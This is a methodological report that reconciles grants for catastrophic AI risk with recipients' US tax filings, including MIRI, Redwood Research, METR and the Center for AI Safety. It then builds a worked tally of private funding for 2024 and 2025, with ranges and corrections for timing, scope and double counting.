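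## Checking totals against recipients' tax filings

The last step of an estimate is to compare funders' grants with the income and spending that recipients report in their tax filings. Income that the grants don't explain suggests that the estimate is missing a donor. If recipients report much less income than the grants total, some of the grants probably belong to another year or went to another legal entity.

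### What to take from Form 990

The first page of a Form 990 gives most figures for two years. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), for example, shows contributions of $595,907 for 2024 beside $1,200,992 for 2023. Four lines matter most:

| Line in Part I | Figure | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Contributions and grants received | Compare with the grants that funders report |
| 13 | Grants paid | Subtract if the estimate also counts the organisations that received them |
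| 18 | Total expenses | Measure the year's work |
| 22 | Net assets | See whether the organisation is saving money or living on past gifts |

The contributions line includes government grants. Part VIII lists these separately, so an estimator can remove them.

A charity has to tell the tax authorities who its large donors are, but US law lets it remove their names from the public copy of its return. An estimator therefore has to look for gifts in the funders' own filings. Charities that make grants name most of their US recipients on Schedule I of their returns, and private foundations name theirs on Form 990-PF, but individuals who give directly file neither.

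It is worth checking that the figures fit together before using them:

Net assets at the end of the year = net assets at the start + revenue − expenses + other changes

The calculation for MIRI in 2024, using figures from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, is 19.66 + 1.53 − 6.51 + 0.56 = $15.24 million. The $0.56 million is a rise in the value of investments that MIRI still held, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue. MIRI's audited accounts include it, which is the main reason they show revenue of $2.07 million instead of $1.53 million. For 2023, the audited accounts also include $224,584 of free office space, which the tax return omits. Either document can be used, but comparing one organisation's audited revenue with the revenue on another's tax return would create differences unrelated to missing donors.

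### When a grant becomes revenue

Under US accounting rules, a recipient records an unconditional grant as revenue when the funder promises it, even if the money will arrive over several years. The recipient records a conditional grant only once it meets the condition. A grant is conditional if the agreement both sets a hurdle, such as raising matching money, and lets the funder keep or recover the money if the recipient fails. Limits on when the recipient may spend the money, or what it may spend it on, are only restrictions and don't delay recording the revenue.

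Suppose that in December 2024 a foundation promises a research group $6 million over three years. If the promise is unconditional, the group records slightly less than $6 million as 2024 revenue, because some of the money will arrive later, and very little in 2025 or 2026. If each $2 million instalment depends on reaching a milestone, the group records $2 million whenever it reaches one. It might employ the same people on the same work in both cases.

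A recipient's revenue can jump in a year when its work hasn't changed, so expenses are the better yearly measure. Contributions are closest to what funders call commitments, although a small organisation may use cash accounting and record only the money it has received. Part XII of the return shows which method it uses.

Matching pledges made up 87% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for MIRI in 2025. These pledges are conditional, so MIRI's revenue for that year may include much less than the amount on the fund's list.

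### What Good Ventures' return adds

Form 990-PF lists the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant, and separates grants paid during the year from those approved for future payment. It can therefore confirm that a grant was paid, which a grants database usually can't.

Good Ventures' *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023 has "2022" printed at the top, but some websites label a return by the year in which its reporting period ends. Most recipients use calendar years, so a payment in November 2022 might appear as a 2023 grant in one database and as 2022 revenue in the recipient's accounts.

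Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists 493 grants worth $357.5 million in the 2024 return, up 11.4%, which implies about $321 million the year before. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total expenses of $377 million for 2024, so the two figures are broadly consistent if they refer to the same year.

Both figures are far below what the donors say they gave. Good Ventures reports funding $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, plus around $4 million of other grants. If Grantable's 2024 return covers the year ending June 2024, half of calendar 2023 falls in that return and half in the one before. The two returns average $339 million, or 59% of the roughly $579 million Good Ventures reports.

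Other payers, such as donor-advised funds, probably account for much of the missing $240 million. Grants promised in 2023 and paid later could explain some of the rest. The return therefore gives only a minimum. The share of AI grants that went through the foundation may not be 59%, because the donors may use different payers for different causes.

Matching names also takes care. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists two general support grants to the Center for AI Safety, for $5.16 million and $4.03 million, one with a San Francisco address and the other with one in "Palto Alto". Form 990-PF doesn't ask for recipients' tax numbers, so a program that matched on name and city instead would treat the Center as two charities.

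### Revenue, expenses and known grants

The table compares selected years for Redwood Research, METR (which tests what AI models can do on their own), the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has a separate row because it files its own return. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | Year | Revenue | Expenses | Known grants and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
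| Redwood Research | 2022 | 12.05 | 12.76 | 10.7, if awarded that year |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | 0.02 | 2.92 | At most 0.01 |
| METR | 2024 | 13.64 | 8.23 | Mostly unidentified |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 6.66 | 0.82 | Probably 5.16 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | 3.58 | 2.39 | 1.62 |
| MIRI | 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | About 19.6 |
| MIRI | 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | At most 0.60 |

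ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows the effect of large grants most clearly. Redwood took in $13.9 million in 2021 and spent $2.3 million. In 2024 it took in only $22,060 but spent $2.9 million from savings. Revenue and expenses were much closer over the whole period from 2021 to 2024, at $36.0 million and $30.6 million.

Open Philanthropy's $10.7 million grant over 18 months would account for 89% of Redwood's contributions in 2022 if it was awarded that year. The grants database gives the award date. At the end of 2024, Redwood's net assets were $1.1 million higher than its revenue and expenses imply. A correction to earlier accounts or an investment gain could explain the difference, and Part XI of the full return should show which.

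Redwood's expenses fell by $9.7 million, or 77%, in 2024. Part of the fall is probably the costs of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers, moving to another return rather than a cut in spending on AI safety research. Redwood's 2022 return lists a head of operations for Constellation, and its 2023 return shows that a related organisation also paid some of Redwood's senior staff. Redwood's research team also shrank, since at least four of its best-paid technical staff left during 2023.

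The $36.6 million grant of November 2025 is more than 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. Unless the grant is conditional, most of it should appear as revenue for 2025.

METR's 2024 surplus equals its year-end net assets, $5,404,631, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so it started the year with nothing on its own books. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another research nonprofit. Its former parent could have passed on some of the $13.6 million METR received in 2024, and funders' lists would show that money under the parent's name. The filing may also omit some of the year's costs, because a related organisation paid six of METR's listed staff a total of $457,601.

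Most of METR's donors are still unidentified. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025. A grant of that size in 2024 would have been only 4% of the contributions METR received that year. An estimator could search other charities' tax returns for METR's name, or ask METR.

The Center for AI Safety started in April 2022 and had $6.66 million of revenue by the end of the year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. The larger of the charity's two Good Ventures grants probably accounts for 77% of that. Open Philanthropy's database dates the smaller one to April 2023, too late to count toward 2022. That leaves about $1.5 million unexplained.

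Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million from nine grantmakers for 2023 and 2024, including $9.19 million from Good Ventures. It dates both Good Ventures grants to 2023. If the charity recorded the larger one, for $5.16 million, in 2022, the $13.0 million total would overstate the grants included in its 2023 and 2024 revenue by that amount.

The second-largest source on Grantable's list is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $2.5 million. It hosts donor-advised funds, so the people behind the grants are unknown. Jaan Tallinn is missing from the top of the list, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,146,000 for the charity in 2024. Tallinn may have given as an individual, or his money may be part of the community foundation's $2.5 million. Adding the $1,146,000 to the $2.5 million could therefore count some of his money twice.

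The same list includes $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024. Observer identified two other AI safety grants from the nonprofit that year, so its known total is about $2.28 million instead of $1.95 million. These grants belong on the industry-linked line.

Siviq lists the Action Fund's 2024 revenue as $3.58 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation of $1,621,000 would account for 45% of that if the money arrived that year. The donors of the rest aren't public, as is usual for a 501(c)(4) organisation.

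Two cryptocurrency gifts made up about 76% of MIRI's contributions in 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous donor of the larger gift limited its use to $2.5 million a year for four years, with the remaining amount, about $5.6 million, for 2025. MIRI still recorded the whole gift as revenue immediately, because the limits restricted the gift's use without making it conditional.

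MIRI's time-restricted funds fell by $2.5 million during 2024, from $8.59 million to $6.09 million, and the drop equals exactly one year's instalment. Its new contributions that year equalled only 9% of its expenses, so counting 2024 grants would miss most of its spending.

These differences partly cancel out across organisations. For 2024, Redwood, METR, MIRI and the Action Fund together had $18.8 million of revenue and $20.1 million of expenses. But in 2021, Redwood and MIRI had $39.5 million of revenue and $9.1 million of expenses. Total revenue and expenses are likely to diverge again for 2025 and 2026, because many organisations are receiving large multi-year grants at once. A comparison with expenses should therefore spread each grant over the years it covers.

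### Organisations and projects that the check misses

The first problem is delay. A charity can take about 11 months to file its return, which then needs time to reach public databases. The latest returns that ProPublica lists for Redwood, METR and MIRI are for 2024. A total for 2024 can therefore be checked now, but a full check of 2025 will probably have to wait until early 2027.

Tax filings rarely show how much a university group spends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for a lab at Cornell in 2025, but Cornell's return covers the whole university. A university's total expenses should never go into the sum. The funder's record of the grant is usually the only usable figure, unless the group publishes its own budget.

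Organisations outside the United States generally don't file Form 990. The fund's 2025 list includes about $1.3 million for two Czech associations, a German one and a Dutch foundation. US charities that make grants abroad usually report the region and amount on Schedule F but not the recipient's name, so searching their returns won't help much either.

The charity register for England and Wales is a partial remedy. It gives each charity's income and spending, with full accounts for all but the smallest. The estimator has to convert pounds to dollars and allow for different year-ends. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate registers, and groups registered only as companies don't appear in any of the three. Some British groups also have a US charity that receives American donations. If the US charity passes that money to the British group, adding the two sets of accounts would count it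 twice.

For-profit recipients don't file Form 990 either. The fund's 2025 list includes three recipients with company names, Augur LLC, Seldon Labs PBC and Ulyssean PBC, which were due to receive a total of $399,000. Even if a company published its accounts, its expenses could include commercial work, so the grant amount is again the better figure.

Projects inside fiscal sponsors are a bigger gap. These eight US charities were due to receive money in 2025 for projects that other people run:

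| Receiving charity | Projects on the list | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Hack Foundation | 2 | $1,784,000 |
| Ashgro | 7, and half of another | $1,609,500 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 4 | $1,197,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2 | $1,088,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 | $897,000 |
| Founders Pledge | 1 | $565,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | $491,000 |
| MIRI | Half of one | $296,500 |
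| **Sum** | **22** | **$7,928,000** |

This is 23% of everything the fund recommended that year, and a search under the projects' own names would miss most of it. Adding the sponsors' total expenses would overcount, because several of them also host projects unrelated to AI. Lightcone's return will also combine the money it holds for others with the $1,311,000 the fund recommended for Lightcone's own work.

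Audited accounts sometimes give more detail than a tax return. MIRI's accounts list a separate balance for AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers about the future of AI. The balance fell from $416,870 to $166,395 in 2024, while MIRI received $310,550 of new restricted money. If all the new money was for AI Impacts, MIRI spent about $561,000 on the project, or 9% of its expenses. Few sponsors' accounts are likely to name every project, so an estimator would have to ask sponsors for the income and spending of each project not named.

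## A worked tally for 2024 and 2025, reconciled with published figures

Private donors committed about $264 million to catastrophic AI risk work in 2024 and about $505 million in 2025, according to the tally below. The work done in those years cost less, roughly $228 million in 2024 and $327 million in 2025. All four figures use the narrow scope rule and leave out industry-linked and political money.

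### Commitments in 2025

The figures already established for eight funders are the starting point. In millions of dollars:

351 (Coefficient Giving) + 60 (Longview) + 30 (Macroscopic) + 29 (the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round) + 10 (Schmidt Sciences) + 10 (AISTOF) + 6 (Manifund) + 3 (Long-Term Future Fund) = 499

Two of these are too high. The Long-Term Future Fund's $3 million was an early guess. Manifund found that the fund's grants database and payout chart both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, so few grants are likely to be missing. About $0.9 million of that was for AI. Macroscopic's $30 million covers all its causes, so counting all of it as AI spending would certainly be wrong. One of its three grants associates works on animal welfare, which suggests removing a third of the money, though this is thin evidence.

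AISTOF stays at $10 million, although Manifund now estimates $15 million for 2025. That estimate is part of an all-time total of $47 million, but AISTOF says it has raised just over $30 million. Scaling the $15 million down in the same proportion gives $9.6 million.

The starting list also omits some funders. Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or over $20 million a year if spread evenly. New funders usually start slowly, so the central value is $15 million. The Future of Life Institute gave about $6 million in grants, excluding its grant to the media company HITRECORD, and probably spent about another $6 million on its own programmes. Small donors and other foundations add at least $2 million.

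The table is in millions of dollars and counts commitments, except that the Future of Life Institute's row includes its own spending.

| Funder | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324 | 351 | 409 | AI fund's public list; its own total; two funds' public lists |
| Longview Philanthropy | 50 | 60 | 70 | Possible AI welfare grants; "over $60 million" is a minimum |
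| Macroscopic Ventures | 10 | 20 | 30 | Unknown share for AI risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 22 | 29 | 31 | Unclaimed matching pledges; recipients with two causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | 5 | 10 | 18 | Scope; a second set of grants |
| AISTOF | 5 | 10 | 15 | Few itemised grants |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | Public records |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 1 | 1 | Public records |
| Future of Life Institute | 6 | 12 | 17 | Grants only; all spending at the 2024 level |
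| Astralis Foundation | 10 | 15 | 20 | Unknown start date |
| Small donors and other foundations | 2 | 2 | 22 | One large announced programme |
| **Gross total** | **441** | **516** | **639** | |
| Overlaps | −20 | −11 | −2 | Donors with more than one adviser |
| **Net total** | **421** | **505** | **637** | |

Two of the high values include uncertain amounts. Schmidt Sciences chose a second set of 21 projects, which Manifund dates to early 2026. If they belong to 2025 instead and are the same average size as the first 27, they add $7.8 million. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund thinks this never materialised, so the money appears only in the high column.

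Outsiders can verify only one overlap, the $1.75 million that AISTOF granted through Manifund. Coefficient Giving and another adviser may also have both counted up to about $18 million. The central column uses the midpoint, $9 million, which brings the total overlap to about $11 million. Subtracting the same amount from the original $499 million would leave $488 million.

The low and high totals assume that every row errs in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the distance from the central total to each end of the range is:

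√(sum of the squared distances for the individual rows)

This gives about $470–570 million. But some errors are probably correlated, because an estimator who is strict about what counts for one funder will be strict about the others too. The true uncertainty therefore lies between the two ranges.

### Commitments in 2024

The starting figures for 2024 are $168 million for Coefficient Giving, about $41 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, just under $30 million for Longview and about $5 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, which total roughly $244 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $41 million covers all causes, and probably $23–34 million of it was for AI, with a central value of $28 million.

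| Funder | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 155 | 168 | 196 | Same proportions as in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 23 | 28 | 34 | Unclassified grants |
| Tallinn's other gifts | 0 | 5 | 10 | Unknown share for AI risk |
| Longview Philanthropy | 20 | 28 | 35 | Less than half of its 2025 figure |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | 4 | 5 | AI grants; all grants |
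| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 12 | 17 | Half, two thirds or all of its spending |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 5 | 10 | 30 | No published figure |
| AISTOF | 2 | 4 | 7 | What Manifund's all-time estimate leaves for before 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 5 | 10 | Unknown start date |
| Manifund, small donors and other foundations | 2 | 5 | 22 | Mostly a guess |
| **Gross total** | **220** | **269** | **366** | |
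| Overlaps | −10 | −5 | −1 | About half the 2025 overlap |
| **Net total** | **210** | **264** | **365** | |

The central value for Macroscopic is half its 2025 value, assuming it grew about as fast as Coefficient Giving and Longview. If the errors are independent, the 2024 range narrows to about $245–305 million. The guesses for the last five funders and groups in the table (from the Future of Life Institute down) add $36 million to the central total, so the total for well-documented funders alone is about $230 million.

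The industry-linked line is small in both years. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund had over $10 million, and Manifund reports that most of this was distributed in 2024 and 2025, which suggests about $5 million a year. Adding the OpenAI nonprofit's known safety grants, without counting its gift to the fund twice, brings the 2024 line to about $6 million. The 2025 line is between $5 million and $6 million. There is no reliable figure for the 2025 political line until Public First Action's tax return is available.

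### From commitments to a year's work

Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025, and many of its grants last more than a year. The AI fund's records include $11.5 million over two years for a policy think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The grant to BlueDot lasts three years. Two years is a reasonable central assumption for grant length.

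Every grant is assumed to start on 1 July, as in the earlier conversion of Coefficient Giving's portfolio, so the last quarter of each two-year grant from 2023 falls in 2025. The other funders' grants are assumed to last one year.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published a comparable total for 2023. Outside counts of its database total about $46 million for 2023 and $64 million for 2024. If both counts missed the same share, the full figure for 2023 was about $120 million. This is a weak estimate, but halving it would lower the two-year result for 2025 by only $15 million.

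| Length of Coefficient Giving's grants | Its share of 2025 spending | Other funders | Total | Fall from $505 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $260 million | $125 million | $385 million | 24% |
| Two years | $202 million | $125 million | $327 million | 35% |
| Three years | $175 million | $125 million | $300 million | 41% |

The three-year row assumes that Coefficient Giving also committed $120 million in 2022. Slow hiring would lower all three totals.

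With two-year grants, the same method gives $228 million for 2024, if Coefficient Giving committed $120 million in each of the two previous years and other funders gave as much in 2023 as in 2024. Spending on the work therefore grew by about 43% in 2025, while commitments grew by 91%. The 43% figure is more useful to a donor who wants to know how crowded the field is becoming, though it depends on more assumptions.

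### Can the climate comparison be right as well?

The ratio in Coefficient Giving's appeal for new funders implies $450–750 million of AI safety and security philanthropy in 2024. If that range is right, the central tally is missing $186–486 million. Even the lower figure is more than all of Coefficient Giving's own commitments that year.

The high column closes $101 million of the gap. Adding all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which it puts at $30 million for 2024, would still leave $55 million unaccounted for. The donors it advises could in principle supply this. But to close the whole gap from the central tally, 20 donors would have to give an average of $9.3 million that no other row includes. Some donors give that much, but an average that high would be surprising.

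The appeal also describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving's $168 million is 64% of the central tally, but 37% of $450 million and 22% of $750 million. The description fits the tally best, $450 million tolerably and $750 million badly.

Rounding in the ratio could bring the climate-based figure down to $360 million, just inside the tally's high value, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other. More likely, the figures differ because Coefficient Giving used a wider definition of safety and security, and perhaps also counted some private gifts that outsiders can't see. The climate comparison is a good reason to take the upper half of the 2024 range seriously, but it doesn't justify changing the central value without a list of the missing funders.

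### From the published totals to the tally

The itemised total of $154 million for 2024 needs the largest corrections. Four entries probably account for $111 million of it: $64 million from Coefficient Giving, $13 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and $30 million for the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency. The other $43 million may include funders that have their own rows in the tally, so the first step is to remove it to avoid counting them twice.

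| Step from $154 million | Change | New total | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the unexplained part | −$43 million | $111 million | Unclear |
| Use Coefficient Giving's own total | +$104 million | $215 million | Scope, unpublished grants |
| Add the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other AI grants | +$15 million | $230 million | Omitted grants |
| Add Longview | +$28 million | $258 million | Omitted funder |
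| Replace the cryptocurrency allowance with estimated spending | −$18 million | $240 million | Valuation |
| Add Tallinn's other gifts and the smaller funders | +$29 million | $269 million | Omitted funders |
| Subtract overlaps | −$5 million | $264 million | Double counting |

Of the $104 million, at least $56 million is grants under other labels, and up to $48 million is late entries and other donors' money.

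Manifund's rows for 2025 are much closer to the tally:

| Step from $566 million | Change | New total | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Coefficient Giving's own total | −$58 million | $508 million | Mostly scope |
| Remove other causes at Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | −$16 million | $492 million | Scope |
| Lower the estimate for AISTOF | −$5 million | $487 million | Valuation |
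| Add the Future of Life Institute, Astralis and small donors | +$29 million | $516 million | Omitted funders |
| Subtract overlaps | −$11 million | $505 million | Double counting |

The first step is the least reliable. The AI fund's list includes the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which funds work on catastrophic AI risk. If Coefficient Giving's $351 million excludes policy, the tally wrongly leaves out this grant and others like it. The size of the step also changes as Coefficient Giving edits its records. Manifund saw the 2025 total for Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fall from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, which alone reduced the difference from about $70 million to $58 million.

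The next table groups the steps by cause and also includes the conversion to a year's work. The last column sums the absolute values of the two changes.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | −$36 million | −$178 million | $214 million |
| Unpublished grants and omitted funders | +$120 million | +$29 million | $149 million |
| Scope | +$56 million | −$74 million | $130 million |
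| Valuation | −$18 million | −$5 million | $23 million |
| Double counting | −$5 million | −$11 million | $16 million |

(The 2024 column leaves out the unexplained $43 million.)

Timing matters most because commitments grew so fast in 2025. When they were growing more slowly, the missing grants mattered more. The order of the second and third causes isn't certain, because if late entries and other donors explain only half of the $48 million assigned to them, another $24 million moves to scope, which then comes second. Double counting comes last, only $7 million behind valuation, and it is larger than valuation for 2025 alone. Double counting would matter much more if an estimator added a row for individual donors, many of whom have advisers.

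### A checklist for anyone's total

These questions are in the order in which they are worth asking. The amounts show what each mistake would do to the tally.

| Question | How a mistake appears in the figure |
|---|---|
| Does the total measure promises or a year's work? | Spending jumps in the year of a large multi-year grant and then falls. For 2025, using commitments as spending adds $178 million. |
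| Where does Coefficient Giving's figure come from? | Its share of the total looks too small. Filtering by the AI label removes $104 million from 2024. |
| Does the total include funders that don't publish their grants? | It closely matches the sum of the public databases. Leaving out Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF removes $90 million from 2025. |
| Does it include only the AI part of mixed portfolios? | A funder's row equals its total for all causes. Two such rows add $16 million to 2025. |
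| Is the latest year complete? | Giving seems to fall in the most recent year, and the fall shrinks in later versions. |
| How does it value cryptocurrency and shares? | One year has a spike that recipients' spending never matches. The $30 million allowance adds $18 million to 2024. |
| Does it subtract transfers between funders? | The total is slightly too high. For 2025 the excess is probably $2–20 million. |
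| Do both years use the same method and funders? | The total grows much faster than the largest funder does. |

Totals that are reasonable by themselves can still give a misleading growth rate if they differ in coverage. Most of the apparent increase from the published $154 million for 2024 to Manifund's $566 million for 2025 comes from funders and grants that the 2024 total left out. The two totals imply growth of 268%, but Coefficient Giving grew by 109% and Longview by somewhat more than 100%, so the smaller funders would have had to expand enormously to make up the difference.

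Asking the second question can also reveal a problem with a figure that looks well supported. Using a database count of $64 million for Coefficient Giving would lower the 2024 tally to $160 million, close to the published $154 million, but the match would not confirm either total because both would rely on the same incomplete records.

Recipients' announcements can help identify transfers between funders. FAR.AI lists Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the main sources of its 2025 commitments, and Open Philanthropy gave that centre at least $55 million in 2019. An estimator who added the centre as a new funder might therefore count Open Philanthropy's money twice. A search for transfers within 2025 would miss this, because Open Philanthropy funded the centre six years earlier.
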